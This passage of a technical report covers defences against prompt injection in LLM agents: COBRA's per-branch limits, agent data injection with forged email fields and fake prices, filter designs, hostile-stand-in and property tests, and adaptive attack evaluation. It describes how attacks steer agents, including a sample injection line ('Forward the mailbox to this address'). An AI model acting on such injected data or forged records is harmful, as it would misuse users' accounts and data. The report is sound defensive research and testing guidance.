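| Redirect an action to another site or address | 24 | 92% | 88% | 100% |
| Call a forbidden tool or give a tool forbidden values | 15 | Not run | Not run | 67% |
| Avoid a limit by switching between web page and tool | 72 | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Supply a value that must come from a trusted source | 33 | 100% | 100% | 55% |
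| Alter a description after the user has approved it | 5 | Not run | Not run | 80% |
| Add an action outside the plan | 9 | 89% | 89% | 67% |
| Use a permission left over from an earlier branch | 10 | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Break a limit through four levels of branches | 5 | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The table shows a success rate of 89% (eight out of nine) for attacks that cause actions outside the plan, which is surprising because a dual LLM design should prevent them. The likely reason is that a plan for a screen often specifies only "click", which doesn't determine what the click will do.

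Only 74 of the attack tests could run on agents without COBRA's features, and the two averages seem to weight each group by its full size instead of counting only those 74 results. UI-TARS is also a small open model, so 94.4% isn't an estimate for the best agents of late 2026. Comparing the two designs is more informative, and shows that planning in advance prevented very few of these attacks.

### How COBRA limits each branch

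COBRA decides what every branch may do before any model reads a web page:

1. The user approves descriptions of the websites and tools that the agent may use. A site description lists operations, such as posting a comment, with the address and fields of each request. Code stores a fingerprint of each description and stops trusting it if anyone changes it.
2. The main model writes a branching program from the user's request and the approved descriptions. If the program needs a critical value that no trusted source can supply, COBRA asks the user for it at this point.
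3. Ordinary code finds the branches in the program. The main model then lists the destinations, tools and values that each branch may use.
4. As the program runs, the filter reads the screen and returns values of a declared type, such as a price or a date. Code evaluates the conditions and chooses the branch.
5. Code checks every outgoing web request and MCP call against the limits of the current branch.

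An inner branch is subject to the limits of the branches that enclose it as well as its own. A branch's permissions expire when the program leaves it. If a limit refers to a missing value or a value of the wrong type, the check fails closed.

A program for buying an item that costs at most 50 dollars might look like this:

```
price = ask_filter("What price does the page show?", returns=Dollars)
if price <= 50:
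    // permitted here: an order for the chosen item,
    // sent to shop.example, with a price of at most 50
    click("Buy")
else:
    // permitted here: no orders
    tell_user("The item costs more than 50 dollars.")
```

Suppose the item costs 80 dollars, but a hostile review displays a price of 40 and the filter returns that. The program takes the first branch and clicks "Buy". If the shop's order request includes the real price of 80, code can check it and block the order, so the attacker chose the branch but couldn't use it to cause harm.

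This works only because the request contains the price. Many shops might send just an item number, and Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge that COBRA then cannot reliably enforce the limit. It would have to read the total from the screen, where the filter may pick up a price from an advertisement or a review instead of the shop's.

### How far COBRA's results go

COBRA kept 97% of the plain dual LLM agent's utility on STEER-Bench, and blocked legitimate actions in four of the 138 tests without an attack. The 97% figure compares COBRA with another restricted design, so it doesn't measure all the utility lost to security. A separate test on 361 computer tasks, with up to five attempts each, measures that loss better. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% of the tasks as a standard agent and 38.8% when it filled both roles in COBRA. For Kimi K2.5, the rate fell from 42.1% to 25.5%. The small UI-TARS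 model improved from 23.5% to 36.8%, but only because GPT-5 did its planning.

The 0% attack success rate also depends on how STEER-Bench defines success. An attack succeeds if the harmful action violates the limits in force at that moment, which are the limits COBRA enforces. If the main model had written a limit that was too loose, a harmful action within it might not have counted. The attackers know how COBRA works but can't see the plan or adapt to it. The result is good evidence that COBRA enforces the limits once they are written, but weaker evidence that the main model always writes the right ones.

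In tests on other benchmarks, COBRA relied heavily on approved site descriptions. Without a description, code can restrict only which sites the agent contacts. On WASP, a set of attacks on web agents, this restriction stopped all five attacks that sent data to another site, but none of the 14 that misused a different function of the same site. For example, a user might ask the agent to comment on a software project, and the attack makes it add an access key to another project on the same server. With approved descriptions, COBRA stopped all 19. Two more attacks depended on the meaning of text in a permitted comment, which the checks can't assess.

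Few websites publish such descriptions. The researchers' tool can draft one by exploring a site. Its drafts contained every operation needed for 18 of 25 tasks on various websites and 18 of 26 on a copy of Reddit. Someone still has to review the drafts and keep them up to date.

COBRA also can't detect what a server does with a valid request. On MCPTox, a benchmark of malicious tools, it stopped all 1,210 attacks that changed the agent's tool call. In the other 13 cases, the call was identical to a legitimate one, and the server did something harmful with it. With COBRA's enforcement, the agent completed 79% of its tasks under these attacks, compared with 100% without it, mostly because its plans were poor.

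Finally, COBRA checks only web requests and MCP calls, so it misses other actions a program can take, such as sending a message through a mail protocol or writing directly to the disk. An email assistant with a handful of tools is easier to protect than an agent that uses a whole computer, because the assistant's trusted code already runs every tool call. The developer can attach a list of permitted tools, recipients and amounts to each branch without describing any websites.

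### Data that a model mistakes for a trusted record

COBRA and CaMeL both depend on knowing which values come from a trusted source. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that make untrusted text appear to come from a trusted source. For example, an email record contains some fields that an outsider writes, such as the body, and some that the mail service fills in, such as the sender. The attacker writes text in the body that a model mistakes for another field, or for a whole second email from someone the user trusts. The attacker doesn't need to insert an instruction, because the agent carries on with the user's task using the attacker's data.

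A program that reads the record follows exact rules about which characters separate fields, so fake separators don't affect it. A language model infers the structure only approximately. Choi and colleagues found that it can treat characters as separators even when the tool has marked them as ordinary text, or when they are the wrong characters. Attacks using complete fake records succeeded 31% to 43% of the time, compared with 12% to 20% for loose fields.

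An obvious defence is to strip anything that looks like a separator from the untrusted fields. Many characters can fool a model, so code has to remove a wide range of them, which damages web addresses, file paths and other legitimate content. The researchers tested six models on JSON records and descriptions of web pages. Each pair of figures in this table is the rate before and after stripping.

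| Model | Attack success, JSON | Correct answers without an attack, JSON | Attack success, web pages | Correct answers without an attack, web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% → 3.0% | 84.8% → 67.9% | 100% → 8.3% | 97.8% → 68.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% → 0% | 83.0% → 70.5% | 100% → 0% | 97.8% → 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% → 0% | 81.2% → 71.4% | 33.3% → 0% | 100% → 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% → 1.5% | 83.9% → 70.5% | 60.0% → 26.7% | 100% → 77.8% |
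| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% → 1.5% | 84.8% → 69.6% | 33.3% → 0% | 97.8% → 67.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% → 3.0% | 83.9% → 72.3% | 93.3% → 18.3% | 97.8% → 80.6% |

Adding a random code to each field name has a smaller drawback. The attacker can't predict the code, so a model can recognise a field without it as fake. On JSON, this reduced attack success to 3% or less and barely changed how often most models answered correctly. On web pages, putting random labels on the buttons reduced attack success to zero unless the attacker guessed the right label.

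In a complete agent, random field names worked less well. Choi and colleagues added 108 data injections to AgentDojo and ran them with GPT-5.2. Without a further defence, 49.1% of them succeeded, compared with 0.2% of the benchmark's ordinary injections. Random field names reduced the success rate of the data injections only to 28.7%. For instance, if the user asks for the total of all transactions, a fake transaction can change the sum even if its field names are wrong.

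A plain dual LLM agent, CaMeL without its policies, still allowed 25.0% of the 108 attacks to succeed, because the filter read the forged records and extracted the wrong values. With its normal policies, CaMeL allowed 23.1%, which the researchers trace to a bug that removed the tags from values the filter had extracted. CaMeL's strict mode stopped every attack, but when there was no attack it completed only 36.5% of the tasks, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent. A classifier trained to detect injections detected none of the attacks.

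The attacks also worked on real products. They made three browser agents, including Claude in Chrome, click buttons that the attacker had chosen. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI ran an attacker's command because it was falsely presented as a recommendation from a project's maintainer. These agents asked the user for approval first, but their explanations repeated the false information. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the reports.

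The simplest remedy for a filter pipeline is never to ask a model for data that trusted code already has. The code gets the real sender, date and message number from the mail service. It can keep these, send the filter only one email body at a time, and add the real values to its own template afterwards. A fake email inside the body then has no sender field to fill and can't become an extra message in the list. Approval requests should use the same stored values instead of the model's account of them.

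### Which designs stop which attacks

The table below compares the attacks with four ways of limiting the filter. "Stopped" means no reply from the filter can make the attack work, provided the trusted code has no errors. "Reduced" means the design makes the attack rarer or limits what it can achieve. The reference column assumes that the main model reads only variable names and that no policies like CaMeL's apply. Agent data injection has no row of its own because it is a way to produce a false value or steer a branch.

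This report rates the risk of a surviving injection as only "reduced" under free rewriting and deletion, because low success rates on standard tests may not last. *AutoDojo* (2026) tried adaptive attacks on five defences that had kept the success rate of standard attacks near zero with GPT-4o-mini, and the adaptive attacks got through four of them. The exception was Progent, which is rule-based, but 22.2% of the data injections in Choi and colleagues' test got past it.

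| Attack | Free rewriting | Deletion | Schema | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving injection | Reduced: the filter removes many, but any text may pass | Reduced: the filter may keep the attacker's exact words | Stopped: no field holds text | Stopped: the main model reads only a name |
| New text from the filter | Not stopped: the filter can write anything | Stopped: code copies only from the source | Stopped: code accepts only listed values and bounded numbers | Stopped: the main model can't read the value |
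| Rejoined text | Not stopped: the filter can combine any words | Reduced: large segments leave fewer misleading joins | Stopped: no source text passes | Stopped: the main model reads none of the text |
| False value | Not stopped: the filter can invent or repeat a lie | Reduced: the filter can't invent a value, but the source may be false | Reduced: range and source checks catch some values | Not stopped: a tool receives the value unread |
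| Omission | Not stopped: a summary can leave out anything | Not stopped: every deletion is permitted | Not stopped: the filter can answer "none", or the form may lack the field | Reduced: code can store the whole original, but a summary may be incomplete |
| Branch steering | Not stopped: false text can change any decision | Not stopped: a misleading selection can change a decision | Reduced: the attacker can choose only among listed answers | Not stopped: a plan can branch on a value that the main model never reads |
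| Harmful content in a referenced value, or in text passed on to a person or another agent | Not stopped: the main model may repeat it | Not stopped: the sender's words may be harmful | Stopped: there is no text to pass on | Not stopped: code inserts the value unread |
| Forced refusal | Not stopped: an email can make the filter fail | Not stopped: code withholds an invalid reply | Not stopped: code withholds an invalid form | Reduced: code can pass on an original without calling the filter |

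## Testing the pipeline with the filter treated as hostile

A schema keeps injected text away from the main model only if the trusted code that enforces it has no errors. A developer can replace the filter with a program that behaves as badly as the checks allow, and so look for errors without writing any attacks. Tests with the real filter then measure how often an attacker can mislead it and how much useful work the pipeline still does.

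### Replacing the filter with a hostile stand-in

The stand-in is a short program that trusted code calls in place of the filter. It returns whichever reply would do the most harm while still passing every check. The developer then looks at the exact text that reaches the main model and what the main model does with it.

| Design | What the stand-in returns | What the developer should see |
|---|---|---|
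| Schema | Every permitted combination of values | Only lines from the developer's template, and no action that the user would have to approve |
| Deletion | "Remove nothing" for a hostile email; the number of the decisive sentence for an honest one | The injection arrives, but the main model has no tool that could carry it out |
| Reference | An attacker's address, a link containing private data, a false bank account | The main model reads only the variable's name, and code stops the address and the link |
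| Free text | The injection itself | Nothing reassuring, because any text can pass |

The email form described earlier has at most 920 possible outputs, so the stand-in can try them all. At two seconds per call to the main model, this takes about half an hour. The design permits some of the harm this test will find. For example, the stand-in can mark all 50 of the day's emails as needing no reply, so the user gets an empty list. The developer has to decide whether that is acceptable, or have trusted code show how many messages the assistant left out.

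With a delete-only filter, the main model may ignore an injection in one run and obey it in the next. To make the test repeatable, the developer can also replace the main model with a program that requests the harmful tool call. If trusted code has withheld the mail tool, the call fails every time.

*ORBIT* (2026), a framework for evaluating the safety of multi-agent systems, includes a "dual-LLM" defence that would fail this test. A quarantined model without tools summarises each tool result, and the main model reads the summary. The quarantined model is prompted to write a factual summary, but a stand-in can return "Forward the mailbox to this address" and the main model will receive it. Despite its name, the defence is a free-text filter, though it may well reduce attacks when the quarantined model follows its prompt.

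### Checking the guaranteed property with random replies

A hijacked filter can also return broken replies, and the guarantee has to survive those. A property test generates thousands of replies and checks after each one that the promised property still holds. For the email form, it might look like this:

```
repeat 100,000 times:
    source = an email from the test set
    marker = a new random string
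    reply  = damage(a valid reply, marker)
    line   = describe(7, source), with reply in place of the filter's
    assert line is "Message 7: unavailable" or line is in PERMITTED_LINES
    assert marker appears nowhere in the main model's context
```

`PERMITTED_LINES` holds the 920 lines that the template can produce for message 7. For a delete-only filter, the test asserts instead that the output is a subsequence of the source's segments. For a reference, it asserts that the main model's context is the same for every reply, apart from the fixed failure message.

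Damaged copies of a valid reply make better tests than strings of random characters, nearly all of which fail in the parser and never reach the later checks. A test can, for instance, cut the reply short, repeat a field, add a field named after the marker, or put the marker in a refusal. Some tests should target quirks of the programming language. Python's standard JSON parser silently keeps the last of two fields with the same name. Python also counts `true` as an integer, so `"days_left": true` can pass a careless range check as 1.

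The search for the marker covers the main model's whole context, including error messages and chat history, so it can reveal a write point that the developer forgot to list. But it would miss text that code had shortened or re-encoded, so the comparison with the permitted lines matters more.

The test also needs undamaged replies that the code must accept. Otherwise a function that rejects everything would pass. The developer should write the assertions from the design without copying the checking code, much as the expected contracts in the study of 496 call sites were written without reference to the programs. A test that reuses the program's subsequence function will repeat any mistake in that function.

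To find out what the tests miss, the developer can delete one line of `check` at a time and rerun them. For example, if every test still passes without the range check, none of them covers it. Zingrillo and colleagues did something similar when they turned off COBRA's protections one at a time.

### Why published attack sets mislead

The stand-in and the property tests don't measure the real filter's judgement, which determines how often a delete-only filter leaves an injection in place or a form contains a false value. Measuring these error rates with a published set of attacks can give very misleading results.

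Nasr and colleagues showed this in October 2025 by testing 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers from a model. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants. In the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and an automated search attempted, at least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them, using up to 800 queries per scenario.

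Stock attacks can make a defence look better than it is, partly because developers often build the defence using examples that resemble the attacks in the test. These attacks can also stop working on newer models for reasons unrelated to the defence. In this study, AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a filter that did nothing would have had a perfect 0% attack success rate. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

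*AutoDojo* found the same pattern in 2026 with ten defences and a much weaker attacker, who had six rounds to revise an attack and learned only whether each attempt had worked. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, success rose from 0% for the stock attack to 28.0% for the revised one against the classifier PIGuard, and from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter. DataFilter's developers had reported 0.2% for the same stock attack with GPT-4o, so even the stock result doesn't carry over reliably to another model and test setup.

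Test results also depend heavily on the strength of the attacker. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, had 16 agents share notes while attacking one model, with up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. They turned off Gemini's separate defences to test the models alone. The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in 87% of scenarios after the first 150 attempts and in 66% by the end. It resisted in all of them when any of three weaker Gemini models ran the attack. An attack success rate therefore means little unless the developer also reports which model wrote the attacks and how many attempts it had.

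These results mostly concern models and filters, and they don't show that limits enforced in code fail in the same way. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. They suggest testing such designs on tasks where untrusted data can affect the plan.

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent, a defence enforced in code that checks each tool call against rules, with the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. Progent reduced the stock attack's success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack tailored to Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time. An adaptive attacker should never do worse than the stock attack, which is always available, so the 2.6% may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. The researchers suspect that disguising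 the injection from Progent also made it less persuasive to the agent. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools of this kind.

### Designing an adaptive test

The attacker's goal has to be something the design still allows. If the main model receives only a completed form, attempts to give it a new instruction will always fail, and the 0% success rate only confirms what the stand-in has already shown. It is more useful to count how often an attacker can get a false deadline accepted, hide an email that needs an answer, or make the filter refuse someone else's message.

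For designs that let text through, the test attack should have a harmless goal. A model may refuse an obviously malicious action because it recognises the harm, even though it would follow other instructions from the same email, and that refusal would make the pipeline look safer than it is. The goals in Kurakin and colleagues' tests were ordinary tool calls unrelated to the user's task, such as recording someone's vital signs after the user had asked to book a tutoring session.

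The attackers should get the filter's prompt, the schema and the checking code, and enough time to use them. In Deep and colleagues' chatbot test, the defence that put security rules at both ends of the prompt had a worst leak score of 0.05 after 25 rounds and 0.95 by round 277. The defences that broke tended to break suddenly after a long period of near-zero scores, so a short test gives little warning. At least one person should also try to break the pipeline by hand, since people succeeded where the automated search did not.

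The test should use the same models as the finished application. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that attacks developed on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. Attacks developed against GPT-5 itself sometimes worked, so testing a GPT-5 pipeline with attacks from the small models would make it look safer than it is. They also found that some attacking models refuse to write injections, which lowers the success rate even if the defence does nothing.

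Ordinary code should determine whether an attack succeeded by checking what the main model received and which actions ran. Nasr and colleagues found that automated attackers can learn to get high scores without achieving the real goal, so they checked every successful attack by hand.

### What zero successes can show

Suppose an attack works with probability *p* on each independent attempt. The chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

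*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

After 100 attempts with no success, the true success rate could therefore still be about 3%. The table applies these bounds to a pipeline that reads 10,000 documents a day.

| Attempts without a success | Upper bound on the attack success rate | Most failures to expect if every document is an attack | Most failures to expect if one document in 1,000 is an attack |
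|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | About 300 a day | About 2 a week |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 a day | About 4 a year |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 2 a day | Less than 1 a year |

The true rate may be far lower than the bound, or even zero. But with testing alone, the developer would need about 11 million attempts without a success to bring the bound below one failure a year under constant attack. A single success in 3,000 attempts raises the bound from 0.10% to about 0.16%.

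The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble future attacks. If 3,000 test emails are 30 attacks, each sent with 100 different names, they may reveal little more than 30 attempts would, and the bound for 30 is almost 10%. Attempts in an adaptive search build on one another, so the formula doesn't strictly apply to them either. Future attacks may also differ from the tests because a real attacker will repeat whatever works best.

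An attack that usually fails can still succeed if it is repeated. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed more than 99% of the time. Some scenarios must therefore be much harder to attack than others, so the developer should record results for each scenario as well as the average.

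Some properties can be proved from the code instead of estimated as a percentage. For example, a delete-only filter can't insert a sentence of its own, however many emails an attacker sends. The guarantee can still fail if the reviewer misread the code or if another part of the program bypasses it. The property tests are meant to catch those mistakes.

Dongol's proof for the tagged dual LLM agent covers only one plan, so an agent that writes a new plan for every request needs either a more general proof or a check on each plan. An acceptance report should list proved properties separately from measured rates, so that readers don't mistake "no successes in 3,000 attempts" for proof that an attack is impossible.

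### What to record

The developer should record these figures with the complete pipeline:

- the attack success rate for each goal, with the attacking model and the number of attempts
- utility without an attack and utility under attack
- the share of honest documents that the pipeline withheld, and how often it removed something the task needed
- the typical delay and the delay for the slowest 5% of documents
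- the number of model calls and the cost per task
- the change in each of these figures when one protection is off

PIGuard blocked too much in Nasr and colleagues' test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, reducing utility from 74% to 39%. It reduced the stock attack's success rate to 0%, but the adaptive attack still succeeded in 71% of scenarios.

The stock attack can also fail without any defence. In *AutoDojo*'s tests it worked against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time, so every defence in front of that model appeared to work. Narisetty and colleagues had the same problem with AgentDojo's Workspace suite. Their undefended agent read the injections and ignored them all, so they couldn't use the suite to measure how much protection Progent added. They confirmed that the agent could carry out three of the six attack goals when asked directly, so inability doesn't explain why the attacks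 with those goals failed.

An average attack success rate can hide a group of tasks on which attacks succeed more often. *AutoDojo* sorted user requests by how much they leave to outside content. With GPT-4o-mini protected by PIGuard, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of tests where the user specified everything and in 54.2% of tests where the user asked the agent to do whatever a document said.

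Other mistakes also leave a recognisable pattern in the figures:

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Low attack success, low utility | The filter withholds nearly everything | The share of honest documents withheld |
| Low attack success with and without the defence | The main model ignores these attacks, or can't perform the action | Whether it performs the action when the user asks |
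| Adaptive attacks do worse than stock attacks | The adaptive attacker is weak, or its model refuses | The text of the failed attempts |
| Attack success rises when the filter times out | A fallback fails open | What the main model received after each timeout |
| Utility is good without an attack, but poor with one | One hostile passage makes code reject the whole document | Whether the filter handles each author's text separately |
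| Turning a protection off changes nothing | Another protection stops the same attacks, or the test never reaches this one | The result with both turned off |
| Cost per task falls sharply | The agent gives up early | The number of completed tasks |

A protection can also have drawbacks that its security results don't show. In the Progent test, utility under attack fell from 45% to 27%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Bhagwatkar and colleagues' corrections to AgentDojo are a reason to read some of the failed tasks too, since a faulty test can be mistaken for lost utility.

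### Acceptance checklist and retests

The design is ready for approval when the developer can confirm the following:

1. The inventory lists every write point, and each one has a limit in trusted code.
2. With the hostile stand-in, the main model receives only what the design permits, and someone has explicitly accepted the harm that remains.
3. The property tests pass for valid, damaged, late and missing replies, and at least one test fails when the developer removes any single check.
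4. No failure of the filter sends the original text, the raw reply or an error containing either of them to the main model.
5. People and automated attackers who knew the design have tried to break it, and the report gives their budget and results.
6. The report states upper bounds for measured rates and lists proved properties separately.
7. Utility, wrongly withheld documents, delay and cost are acceptable on the application's own documents.

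The developer should set the limits in the last item before running the tests, because afterward it is tempting to accept whatever utility the finished design has. The developer should also rerun some of the tests after later changes to the pipeline.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New filter model or supplier | Property tests with the new supplier's refusals and errors; adaptive attacks; utility, delay and cost |
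| New main model | The stand-in test, adaptive attacks and utility |
| New field, or a wider range for an old one | The stand-in test with every new value, property tests and adaptive attacks on that field |
| New fallback, retry or error message | Property tests for every kind of failure, after updating the inventory |
| New tool or looser policy | The stand-in test, including the version that also replaces the main model |
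| New parser or sentence splitter | Property tests and the share of honest documents withheld |

A supplier may also update a model without changing its name. The developer should request a fixed version where the supplier offers one, and otherwise run a small set of the same tests every week. The stand-in and property tests for the checking code don't call a model, so they can run automatically after every code change.
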